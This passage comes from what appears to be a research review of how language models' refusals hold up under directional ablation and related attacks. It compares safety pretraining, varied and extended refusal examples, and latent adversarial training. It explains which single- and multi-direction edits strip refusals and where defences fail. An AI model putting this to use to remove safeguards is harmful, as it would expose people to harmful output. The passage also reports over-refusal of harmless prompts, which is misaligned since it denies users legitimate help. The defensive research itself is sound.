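Each step in the table builds on the previous ones, so the figures don't show what refusal dialogues would do on their own. They also concern fine-tuning, which changes many weights slightly, so they may not apply to ablation, which is a different kind of disturbance.

### The checkpoints under ablation

In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested six of these checkpoints and four open chat models (the standard SmolLM2, GLM-4 9B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B). They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after ablating one direction in it. GPT-5 labelled the replies as refusals or non-refusals.

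Of the six checkpoints, the one with the full recipe lost the fewest refusals when its internals were edited. The checkpoint trained on filtered and rephrased text with tags changed only slightly, and adding refusal dialogues instead of tags also reduced the loss of refusals. The checkpoint trained on filtered and rephrased text alone refused harmful prompts most often before the edit but answered many of them afterwards. The unfiltered and filter-only checkpoints also lost refusals. Among the open chat models, Llama 3.3 had the largest drop in refusals and Qwen3 had none. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed rare throughout.

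According to the paper's summary, "refusal-only" training was the most fragile, but none of the six checkpoints fits that description. The checkpoint trained on refusal dialogues was also trained on filtered and rephrased text, and its refusals held up better than those of the checkpoint trained on the same mixture without the dialogues. The closest match is the unfiltered checkpoint, whose refusal examples came only from instruction tuning. It lost refusals, but so did two checkpoints trained on filtered text. If anything, these results suggest that refusal dialogues in pretraining help, at least when combined with rephrased text.

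The full recipe's lead may also come partly from later training. In the names of the released models, Maini and colleagues label that model's instruction-tuning mix version 9 and the other five models' mix version 4.

### What 50 prompts can show

The paper has no error bars, but it's possible to estimate them. A refusal rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 prompts and a rate of 50%, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±14 points. At a rate of 90%, the interval is about ±8 points.

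Testing one model before and after the edit is more precise, because both tests use the same prompts. If the edit had no systematic effect, each prompt whose label changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. The chance that five changed prompts all go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, and for six it is about 3%. A model therefore has to lose at least six refusals, or 12 points, for the loss to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

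Ranking the checkpoints is harder because it means comparing two losses. If one checkpoint lost 10% of its refusals and another lost 20%, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±14 points, so the two losses could easily be equal. A loss of 10% against one of 30% would be a clear difference. The results can therefore separate checkpoints that lost few refusals from those that lost many, but probably can't rank the checkpoints within either group. Each recipe was also represented by a single trained model, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training, which more prompts wouldn't remove.

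The labels look fairly reliable. Two people labelled the replies of all 20 models (ten originals and ten edited copies) to ten of the prompts and agreed on 195 of 200. GPT-5's counts of refusals per model correlated with theirs at about 0.98, compared with 0.75 for a phrase list. But errors on individual replies can cancel out in these counts, and the labels don't distinguish harmful answers that are useful from broken text.

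### One edit, possibly aimed at the wrong direction

Agnihotri and colleagues used only one kind of edit, which is a bigger worry. A model can resist one edit but lose almost all its refusals under another, as Gemma 4 did in Young's tests.

This edit is also odd. As the paper describes it, the researchers subtracted each group's mean from its activations, pooled the results, and ablated the direction along which they varied most, rather than the difference of means. But subtracting the group means removes the difference that defines the refusal direction.

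The two-dimensional example from the first section shows the problem. Suppose the harmful prompts have activations (11, −2) and (3, 4), and the harmless ones (8, −6) and (0, 0). The means are still (7, 1) and (4, −3). Subtracting each group's mean leaves (4, −3) and (−4, 3) in both groups, so the edit would remove the direction (0.8, −0.6). That direction is perpendicular to the refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8), so the harmful mean would still extend 5 units along r after the edit.

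The edit reduced refusals in several models, so it must have affected something relevant to refusal. Some harmful prompts trigger refusal more strongly than others, and this variation may lie partly along the refusal direction. The code may also differ from the description. Either way, a checkpoint may have kept its refusals because the edit missed what they depend on. Tags could make the edit more likely to miss it if they add a strong source of variation that has little to do with refusal.

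Hadetskyi and colleagues also found almost no loss in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but a large loss in the 8-billion-parameter one, so the result for the larger model doesn't extend to the whole Qwen3 family.

### Filtering out knowledge

Filtering can also protect a model by leaving it without the knowledge needed for a harmful answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered knowledge relevant to biological threats out of the pretraining data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens meant to teach them that knowledge. Harmless fine-tuning didn't change their scores on the threat-related test either. Attacks on the models' internal activations were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to complete the answer without seeing the options.

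This robustness comes from missing knowledge and has little to do with refusal. Ablating the refusal direction might stop such a model from refusing, but it wouldn't supply the missing facts. The approach suits harms that depend on specialised knowledge, but it can't do much about harassment or fake news, which any fluent model can write.

Models can also work out harmful answers from harmless facts. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 135-million-parameter models on an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Stating that a particular drug causes heart failure counted as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug when asked for one that causes heart failure counted as harmful. The team removed every harmful statement from the pretraining data, but the model still gave harmful answers in 30.6% of prefilling attacks and 43.2% of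 tests after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting the harmful statements instead of removing them led to higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing all mention of harmful effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

Li and colleagues also tested SafeLM, the safety-pretrained model that Maini and colleagues released. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to more than 75% of requests, and to more than 60% even with SafeBeam. The recipe's advantage under arithmetic fine-tuning evidently doesn't hold when someone deliberately tries to remove the safety training.

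Li and colleagues' alternative inserts a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after each stretch of pretraining text, so that the model learns to check what it has just written. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, harmful fine-tuning then raised attack success only to 7.0%. That figure applies when the provider mixes some of its own examples into the fine-tuning data and prompts the model to start each check. Without those two measures, as with open weights, attack success was 79.5%. They did not test ablation.

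### From the base model to the final chat model

Developers can also act during post-training. Labunets compared the published checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the one after preference training, and two after reinforcement learning. For each, he computed the difference of means and measured refusal on 60 harmful prompts before and after ablating it.

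The base model hardly refused anything, and ablation made almost no difference. The four later checkpoints refused nearly every prompt before ablation. The fine-tuned checkpoint already had a direction that controlled refusal, but ablating it removed far fewer refusals than in the three checkpoints that followed. Taken at face value, these results suggest that preference training and reinforcement learning made refusal easier to remove.

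However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any stage, because each checkpoint continues from the one before with a new objective, new data and more training steps. The larger loss of refusals after preference training could come from contrasting good answers with bad ones, from the prompts in the preference data, or from further training. To separate these, someone could train one copy of the fine-tuned checkpoint on the preference pairs and another on only the chosen answers, for the same number of steps. If refusals became equally easy to ablate in both copies, the contrast with bad answers would not be the cause.

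Ablation can't remove refusals that a model doesn't make, so the base model's result is weak evidence about whether a usable direction exists before fine-tuning. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used steering instead. They computed a refusal direction in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and added it to the activations of a fine-tuned version, which then refused 85% of inputs, more than the base model refused under the same steering. At least in Llama, then, pretraining had already produced a direction that fine-tuning could connect to refusal. The direction worked less well on the final chat model, and the team suspects that preference training had reduced that model's tendency to refuse. This would fit the OLMo pattern, but it comes from a single unusual case.

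Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, ran something closer to a controlled experiment. They started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B and trained each in three separate ways: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on answers that first reason about safety, and ORPO, a form of preference training. Attack success on the StrongREJECT requests, with over-refusal in brackets, was as follows:

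| Base model | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3% (59.6%) | 6.7% (42.8%) | 1.2% (34.4%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.0% (36.0%) | 7.9% (0.8%) | 0.0% (31.6%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.4% (62.4%) | 4.3% (24.0%) | 3.8% (32.0%) |

Preference training looks best against harmful prompts in this experiment, but the three methods' training data weren't fully matched. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the team gave it 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, while the other two methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from that dataset. The researchers steered the models but never ablated their refusal directions, so the experiment can't confirm or refute the OLMo result. The same nine models would be well suited to testing it.

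### Whether mixed data spreads safety through the model

Agnihotri and colleagues argue that combining filtering, rephrasing, tags and refusals spreads safety cues across the model's representations, so that removing one direction does less damage. They inferred this from the refusals that survived, and did not count directions in any checkpoint, compare layers or try removing more than one direction. The explanation is reasonable, but a badly aimed edit or the full-recipe model's different instruction tuning would produce the same pattern.

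Sam and colleagues came closest to measuring whether the safety signal is spread across many directions in a model's activations. They trained linear classifiers on the activations to tell safe from unsafe web text, and the classifiers did better the earlier the recipe started, especially with tags. But a linear classifier reads activations along a single direction, so its success shows that one direction is enough to separate the two kinds of text. This is not evidence that the signal is spread out, and it could even mean that the signal had become more concentrated. Better separation also did not reliably go with safer behaviour. Starting the recipe at the very beginning gave the clearest separation, but later starts often gave safer models with ordinary text generation.

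A refusal signal spread over many components may still lie along a single direction, and only spreading it over several directions would help against directional ablation. Suppose ten components each add 0.5 units along r, for a total of 5. Deleting any one of them leaves 4.5 units, so refusal looks well distributed, but ablating r removes all 5. Nguyen and colleagues found a roughly even distribution like this in Gemma after ordinary fine-tuning and after ORPO, where all the components they examined had similar effects on refusal. Steering a single attention head in the fine-tuned model did little. In the ORPO model, steering the whole residual stream away from refusal lowered over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4%, although attack success on harmful prompts rose only slightly.

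Labunets measured spread over directions in the OLMo checkpoints using stable rank, which is 1 when vectors lie along one line and rises as they fan out. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, the stable rank of the refusal activations, the refusal direction and its length all barely changed. Yet ablation removed many more refusals from the later checkpoints. Something other than these three properties must explain the difference, so even a measured increase in spread would need a matching ablation test to show whether refusals had become harder to remove. Labunets ran such tests on the same model, varying the opening words of its refusals.

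## The wording and length of refusal examples

Chat models tend to refuse in the same few words, such as Llama 2's "I cannot" and "I apologize". Labunets argues that this repetition is one reason why removing a single direction can switch refusal off, which suggests varying the opening words as a remedy. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, instead tried longer refusals that explain the topic, refuse and give a reason. Both remedies change only the training examples, so developers could adopt them easily if they work.

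### How a repeated opening concentrates the training signal

Labunets starts from the loss on the first token of a refusal. Let h be the last layer's activation at the point where the model is about to begin its answer. The model has a vector w for every token in its vocabulary, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix W. It scores each token by the dot product w·h, plus a constant, and converts the scores into a list of probabilities p. If the refusal in the training example begins with token r, the loss is −log p(r), and its gradient with respect to h is

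W(p − e)

where e is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of r.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "I", "Sure" and "Here", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. If the refusal begins with "I", then p − e = (−0.9, 0.6, 0.3), and the gradient is

−0.9 w("I") + 0.6 w("Sure") + 0.3 w("Here")

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards the vector for "I" and away from the vectors for the words the model would otherwise have used. Once the model gives "I" a probability of 0.99, no entry of p − e is larger than 0.01 in magnitude, so the push becomes very small.

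The Wp part of the gradient varies across harmful prompts because the model predicts different responses to them. But if every refusal begins with "I", every gradient also contains the same vector, −w("I"). Unless Wp cancels this vector, the gradients all point in much the same direction.

Training changes weights, though, which in turn shifts activations. For a gradient g and a small step of size η, the shift is about −ηJJᵀg, where J describes how the activation responds to each weight. To measure these shifts, Labunets took one tiny training step on each example in OLMo 2 1B, recorded how the activation moved and then restored the weights. In the middle of the network, steps on refusals moved activations along the model's existing refusal direction on average, while steps on harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way.

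The main axis of the shifts only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56 across seven prompt sets. The other directions in which the shifts varied depended more on the prompt set than on whether the training text was a refusal. Training on the first token therefore seems to account for a good part, but not all, of the refusal direction in this model.

### Stable rank

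Stable rank puts a number on how concentrated a set of vectors is. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix M with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, then

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Each σ² is the sum of the vectors' squared components along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line and n if they are spread equally over n of these directions.

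For the opening tokens themselves, the calculation is exact. Stack the lists e for N refusals into a matrix E. Refusals with different first tokens have their 1s in different columns, so the columns are perpendicular, and the squared singular values are just the number of refusals that begin with each token. These numbers add up to N, which gives

sr(E) = N / (count of the commonest first token) = 1 / (largest first-token frequency)

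With 80 refusals:

| First tokens | Largest frequency | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| The same one in all 80 | 80/80 | 1 |
| One in 60, another in 20 | 60/80 | 1.33 |
| One in 60, 20 others used once each | 60/80 | 1.33 |
| Eight, each used ten times | 10/80 | 8 |

Adding many rare openings doesn't help by this measure if one opening still dominates. Neither does rewording the rest of the sentence, since "I cannot help" and "I won't do that" both begin with "I". Llama 2's two stock phrases also began with "I" and opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests, so the stable rank of those openings was at most 1/0.961, or 1.04.

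The gradients may be less spread out than the openings. If the matrix P stacks the predictions for all examples, the gradients form the matrix (P − E)Wᵀ, so two tokens with similar vectors in W contribute nearly the same direction. The gradients then pass back through the later layers to the middle ones, where ablation works best in this model. Labunets proves that if every example passed through the same invertible linear map, the map could change the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest.

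This guarantee soon becomes useless over many layers. With κ = 2 in each of eight layers, the stable rank could still change by as much as a factor of about 65,000 in either direction. Real layers also act differently on different prompts. The mathematics gives a reason to expect varied openings to produce a more spread-out refusal signal, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

### Gradients and prompt subsets in a frozen model

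For the first measurement, Labunets chose 80 harmful prompts that OLMo 2 1B refuses with an answer beginning with "I". He paired each prompt with a refusal drawn at random from a pool of 1 to 16 short phrases, all with different first tokens, and computed the gradients that training on these pairs would produce. The stable rank of these gradients rose overall as the pool grew. In the last layer it soon levelled off, because the predictions P came from a model that never changed. As the gradients passed back from the last layer to layer 7, near the middle of the model, their stable rank grew by a factor of 2.27 on average (1.93 to 2.47 across the nine pool sizes).

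The stable rank of the openings themselves predicted the stable rank of the gradients less closely. At layer 7, the gradients' stable rank was between 0.50 and 1.94 times that of the openings, depending on the pool. The model did not train on any of these pairs, so this experiment could not test whether training on them would make its refusals harder to ablate.

A second analysis did include ablation but varied the prompts instead of the training. Labunets used a public safety dataset, which pairs each prompt with a written response, to assemble nine sets of 80 prompts that the model refuses. The responses in each set had between 1 and 16 distinct first tokens. For each set, he subtracted the mean activation on harmless prompts from the activations on the harmful prompts and computed the stable rank of the differences. Sets with more varied openings had a higher stable rank in the middle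 and late layers. On these sets, ablation increased harmful answers less and reduced refusals slightly less.

Training cannot explain these differences, because the model was the same throughout. Prompts whose written refusals begin differently probably also differ in subject or phrasing, and a single average direction will fit varied prompts less well than similar ones. The model's own refusals also varied far less in their opening words than the written ones did. The analysis supports a link between stable rank and resistance to ablation, but it's weak evidence that varied openings cause either.

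### Fine-tuning with varied openings

The controlled test used 40 chemistry questions that OLMo 2 1B normally answers. Labunets paired them with five sets of refusals, which used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens as evenly as possible, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. With 16 different first tokens across 40 examples, the most common one must appear at least three times, so the openings can have a stable rank of at most 40/3, or 13.3. With 12, the maximum is 10.

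Some versions took longer to learn than others. A copy that refuses 30% of questions can't lose more than 30 points, so comparing the copies after equal training could have made one that learned slowly look robust. Labunets instead compared them at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. At these checkpoints, more varied openings were associated with a higher stable rank in the activations and a smaller loss of refusals under ablation.

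He also followed two of the copies throughout training. The largest loss at any point was 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 with 16, or 22 and 15 refusals on 40 questions. If these were independent samples, the 95% interval for the 17.5-point difference would be about ±21 points, so the difference between these two copies could be due to chance. The similar trend across all five copies is more persuasive, though each number of openings had only one training run.

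With both eight and 16 openings, ablation was most effective for a short period around when refusals first peaked, and became less effective with further training. Training length may therefore also affect robustness. The copies were matched by refusal rate but had trained for different numbers of steps, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of training length from that of the number of openings.

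The experiment also differs greatly from the safety training of a large chat model. It used supervised fine-tuning on one 1-billion-parameter model, with harmless questions in English, and the theory doesn't cover preference training or any token after the first. Labunets tested the direction on the same questions he used to estimate it, which favours the attacker, so the figures may overstate how many refusals ablation would remove on new questions. Stable rank can't be the only factor, since it barely changed between OLMo's post-training stages while ablation became much more effective. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

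### Repeated openings and over-refusal

Varied openings may be worth using for another reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, investigated why models refuse harmless questions such as how to blow up a balloon. They split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason that follows it, then rearranged the parts. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals in each arrangement. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares of requests that the model answered were:

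| Form of the refusal examples | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmless (OKTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reason | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 2% | 44% | 46% |
| One of 15 statements, then reason | 2% | 55% | 55% |
| Statement in the middle of the reason | 3% | 58% | 52% |
| Reason only | 2% | 71% | 60% |

Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason made the model decline many more harmless questions than the reasons did alone, even though the phrase contains no refusal, so repetition itself seems to be part of the problem. Using 15 different statements closed at least half of the gap between the stock statement and the reason alone. The model trained on reasons alone was slightly less safe on a second set of harmful requests, answering 6% compared with 2% for the stock statement, but the two were about equal across four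 jailbreak benchmarks (20% and 21%).

Kim and Kim also looked for the words in harmless prompts that most affected the model's first token. After training on stock statements, these words were risky-sounding or irrelevant in about 90% of the prompts, compared with under 3% after training on reasons alone. A fixed opening apparently lets a model learn to associate a word like "kill" directly with the start of a refusal.

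This is compatible with Labunets's account, in which repetition ties many prompts to one response. However, Kim and Kim tested their models only with prompts and never ablated them, so we can't tell from their work whether a shortcut that causes over-refusal is also easier to remove.

### Extended refusals

Abu Shairah and colleagues changed the whole answer. They had GPT-4o write a three-part reply to each of 4,289 harmful prompts from four public datasets. For instance, the reply to a question about faking email addresses describes what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques, and explains that phishing leads to fraud and identity theft. To keep the models useful, the team added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, then fine-tuned three chat models on all 10,000 examples.

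The researchers then removed one direction from each model's weights. They tried many candidate directions and kept the one that removed the most refusals while leaving most replies coherent. The test used 550 harmful questions, and another language model judged the replies. In the table, arrows show values before and after the edit, and all figures except perplexity are percentages.

| Model and training | Refusal | Coherent replies after edit | MMLU | Perplexity |
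|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 | 47.5 → 46.8 | 14.1 → 18.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, extended | 100.0 → 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 → 41.8 | 16.7 → 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 21.6 → 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, extended | 100.0 → 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 → 64.5 | 23.7 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 | 60.9 → 59.6 | 24.1 → 24.7 |
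| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended | 100.0 → 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 → 54.4 | 26.7 → 49.5 |

After the edit, refusal rates fell by 78 to 80 points in the original models and by 3 to 9 points in the models trained on extended refusals. For ordinary users, the training had modest measured drawbacks. Before any edit, it lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and raised perplexity by 2.1 to 2.6. It also made refusals longer, which the researchers acknowledge may annoy people. The damage after the edit, such as the near-doubling of perplexity in the smallest model, affects whoever tries to remove the refusals.

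The researchers did not measure over-refusal, although more than 40% of their training examples were refusals and all three models refused every harmful question after training. Kim and Kim found that moving the refusal statement away from the start of the answer made over-refusal less common, which is somewhat reassuring about the format.

Some of the surviving refusals could be incoherent text, because the judge only labelled replies as safe or unsafe. In the edited Llama, 10.9% of replies were incoherent. Even if the judge counted all of them as refusals, excluding them would leave a refusal rate of 81.8%, four times the original model's. A second classifier, Llama Guard 3, gave 90.4%, 94.6% and 89.3% for the three edited models, in the order of the table. The two judges differ by 7.4 points on the smallest model, more than the maximum of 4 points stated in the paper.

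The replies give a harmless overview before refusing, so an edited model might write the overview but leave out the refusal. A judge would probably label that reply safe, and the study would then count it as a refusal. The high scores are therefore good evidence that the edited models rarely gave harmful answers, but weaker evidence that they still refused.

The comparison also lacks a control for the extra training. The models with extended refusals were trained on 10,000 more examples than the originals, including 4,289 refusals, and further safety training of any kind might have made them more robust. Fine-tuning another copy on the same prompts with short refusals would have shown how much the longer format contributed.

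### Variety across examples or length within them

Abu Shairah and colleagues think that short, uniform refusals produce a concentrated signal in the activations and that longer ones spread it over many dimensions. As evidence, they compared the distance between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts before and after the edit. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the distance fell by 38% with the original training and by 13% with extended refusals. The other models showed the same pattern.

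A smaller fall means that the removed direction accounted for less of the difference between the two groups. This could be because the signal occupies many directions or because the edit removed the wrong one. The distances also don't predict refusal well. After the edit, the harmful and harmless means were closer together in the Llama with extended refusals than in the original Llama (61.0 versus 83.3), yet it refused 92.7% of the questions, compared with 20.7% for the original.

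The timing of the refusal may also matter. After extended-refusal training, a model can open with a neutral explanation whether the prompt is harmful or harmless, then refuse the harmful ones a few sentences later. A direction estimated at the end of the prompt may then carry less information about the refusal. Before any edit, the extended training had brought the means for harmful and harmless prompts closer together in all three models, though only slightly in the smallest, as one would expect if the two kinds of prompt now led to more similar openings.

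Extended refusals also begin in more varied ways. An overview of email spoofing starts with different words from an overview of shoplifting, so the most common first token probably accounts for a much smaller share of answers than in a set of stock refusals. Labunets's formula would then give a high stable rank, and the varied openings could explain the robustness even if length contributes nothing. But each answer still contains an explicit refusal, which in the published example begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot". If most of the refusals use that phrase, the training has moved the repeated wording from the start of the answer to the middle, where the first-token theory doesn't apply.

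An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying both features:

| | Same opening in every example | Varied openings |
|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | Labunets, one opening | Labunets, up to 16 openings |
| Long refusal | Not tested under ablation | Abu Shairah and colleagues |

The two studies can't be treated as one experiment because they used different models, prompts and amounts of training. Neither tested extended refusals that always start with the same neutral phrase. If a model trained on these resisted ablation as well as one trained on the varied version, length would be the better explanation, but if its refusals failed, the varied openings would be. Kim and Kim's models come close to this design: some learned long reasons after a fixed phrase, and others learned the same reasons after varied statements or none. Ablating those models would test the variety explanation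 directly.

### Edits that remove several directions

Neither explanation gives much reason to expect refusals to survive the removal of several directions. In the ideal case of eight balanced openings, each of eight perpendicular directions carries one-eighth of the signal's squared length. Removing one leaves seven-eighths, but removing all eight leaves nothing. With more variety, an edit has to remove more directions, but this protects the model only if removing that many also damages its other abilities, or if the directions found on one set of prompts don't work on others. Labunets names both conditions but didn't study edits that remove several directions.

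The first condition has some support. In the models with extended refusals, when removing a candidate direction eliminated more refusals, it also lowered MMLU scores and raised perplexity more. But Abu Shairah and colleagues removed only one direction at a time, so they could not show how the damage grows when an edit removes more than one.

Ablating a single direction might still suppress differently worded refusals if they share a common component. Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, yet ablating one direction computed from all 11 kinds together suppressed refusals broadly across categories and models. Varied openings could likewise add directions that affect how a model refuses without changing the shared component that determines whether it refuses.

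Other defences have preserved refusal when an edit removed one direction but failed against broader edits. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested several trained defences of this kind on Llama 3 8B. When they repeatedly estimated and removed further directions, even the best defence allowed 58% of harmful requests in the worst case. Brugere and colleagues cite a similar result, in which a defence survived a single-direction edit but failed against one using several directions. Young observes that most defences target the estimate of a single direction.

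None of these results directly concerns extended refusals or varied openings. In their survey of earlier evaluations, Brugere and colleagues list only one kind of ablation for extended refusals, with no comparison to other defences and no repeated training runs. They did not test the method themselves. The nearest evidence comes from OLMo 3.1, if varied wording is what made it harder to edit than OLMo 2. Removing several directions reduced its refusals more than removing the refined single direction did, and an edit that didn't depend on finding directions reduced them most.

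## Training refusal under perturbed activations

Varied openings and extended refusals change only the text that a model learns from. Other methods disturb the model's activations during training and adjust its weights until it refuses anyway, in the hope that it will still refuse when someone disturbs its activations later. Some of these methods search for the most damaging disturbance at every training step, and others remove the refusal direction.

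### One step of latent adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, an optimiser looks for small changes to the input that make a model fail, and the model then trains on the changed input. Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the activations at some layer instead. Let f be the part of the network below that layer and g the part above it, and let θ stand for the weights of both. For prompts x with desired answers y, LAT solves

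min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Here L is the loss on the desired answer, δ is the perturbation and ε is the greatest length it may have. The inner problem finds the δ that makes the desired answer least likely, and the outer problem finds weights that make the model give that answer despite δ. Without the limit ε, δ could overwhelm the rest of the activation and leave the model without the information it needs to refuse.

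The two-dimensional example from the first section shows what happens in one step. There, the mean activation is (7, 1) on harmful prompts and (4, −3) on harmless ones, and the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the upper layers turn an activation h into a probability of refusing

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

with w = r and b = −2.5. The model then refuses the average harmful prompt with probability 92% and the average harmless one with probability 8%.

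With ε = 3, the worst perturbation points straight against w, so δ = −3r = (−1.8, −2.4). It moves the harmful activation to (5.2, −1.4), where the probability of refusing is only 38%. (A real network has no such formula for the worst δ, so an optimiser takes repeated gradient steps and shortens the result whenever it exceeds ε.) Training then holds δ fixed and lowers the loss −log P, whose gradient with respect to w is

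−(1 − P)(h + δ)

This gradient is about six times as long as it would be without the perturbation, because the undisturbed model already refuses and has little left to learn. A step of size 0.1 against the gradient changes w to (0.92, 0.71) and b to −2.44, with these effects on the probability of refusing:

| Activation | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 92% | 99% |
| Harmful, perturbed | 38% | 80% |
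| Harmless | 8% | 29% |

The step also made the model refuse more harmless prompts, so when researchers use LAT to strengthen refusal, they add a loss on harmless prompts, which they compute without perturbation.

Ablation differs from the perturbations used in latent adversarial training (LAT). In the example, ablation moves the harmful activation by 5 units, which exceeds ε, the limit on the size of LAT's perturbations. LAT also perturbs only one layer or a few, so later layers can restore the refusal signal along the same direction, whereas ablation removes that direction at every layer.

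### Untargeted and targeted perturbations

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used the untargeted form above, in which δ only has to make the desired answer less likely. They wanted to protect against failures that developers can't foresee, and by perturbing activations they could provoke such failures without finding the inputs that cause them. They said they were not aiming to make models resist someone with access to the activations.

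The largest model the researchers tested was Llama 2 7B. They first fine-tuned it on a mixture of good and bad text that contained trojans, trigger words that set off a nonsense reply. They then used latent adversarial training (LAT), training the model on 10,000 good examples while perturbing its activations at layer 4 of 32. For comparison, they trained another version while perturbing the embeddings, the vectors that first represent the tokens. On one dataset, LAT removed the harmful text with less damage to performance on good text than embedding-space training caused, and on the other the two methods were about equal. LAT removed trojans better on one dataset and worse on the other, and some settings of both methods entrenched them. The researchers found LAT sensitive to the choice of layer, and they did not test jailbreaks.

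In the targeted form, δ has to produce a particular bad answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, paired each harmful prompt with a refusal c and a harmful answer u. The perturbation lowers

−log P(u) − log(1 − P(c))

while the weights lower the same expression with c and u exchanged, plus a loss on harmless prompts. The team perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit, and only at the tokens of the prompt.

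The results on Llama 3 8B were good against attacks that work through text. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the prompt, and GCG adds an optimised suffix to it:

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

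The last version combined two kinds of perturbation, so the table doesn't show how much LAT contributed on its own. With untargeted perturbations, the model resisted several attacks about as well but did much worse against prefilling and GCG. The researchers did not try ablation.

Embedding-space training, also called continuous adversarial training, can make a model overcautious. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) counted refusals on 5,700 harmless MMLU questions. The original Zephyr 7B refused none and a trained version refused 217. Trained versions of Phi-3 Mini and Mistral 7B refused at most 20.

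### LAT models under ablation

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested LAT against ablation directly. They started from the Llama 2 7B chat model, whose refusals come from ordinary fine-tuning, and used the code from Casper and colleagues to train one version with embedding perturbations and another with untargeted perturbations at the fourth layer. They computed a refusal direction for each model from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, ablated it at every layer and token, and counted refusals on 520 harmful prompts:

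| Model | Refusal after ablating its own direction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% | 33.9% to 42.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.4% | 16.9% to 23.9% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 13.7% to 20.1% |

The LAT model kept the fewest refusals, although the team had expected LAT to protect the refusal signal by scattering it. It was only 3.5 points more vulnerable than the original model, and this difference could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 2.4 if the two results are independent. The advantage of embedding-space training is much too large to be due to chance.

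To see how each model arranged its refusal signal, the team took each pair of prompts and subtracted the activation on the harmless prompt from the activation on the harmful one. They then measured how much of the variance in these differences lay along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The top two directions accounted for about 54% and 20% of the variance in the LAT model, compared with 49.4% and 4.8% in the original model and 43.8% and 4.8% in the embedding-space model.

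Labunets measured spread by stable rank. Calculated from these shares, it is about 1.9 for LAT, 2.0 for the original model and 2.3 for embedding-space training. The order matches that of the refusal rates, as Labunets's account would predict, but there are only three models and the differences in stable rank are small.

The picture changes when the attacker may borrow a direction from another model. Refusal rates were then:

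| Model | Own direction | Original model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

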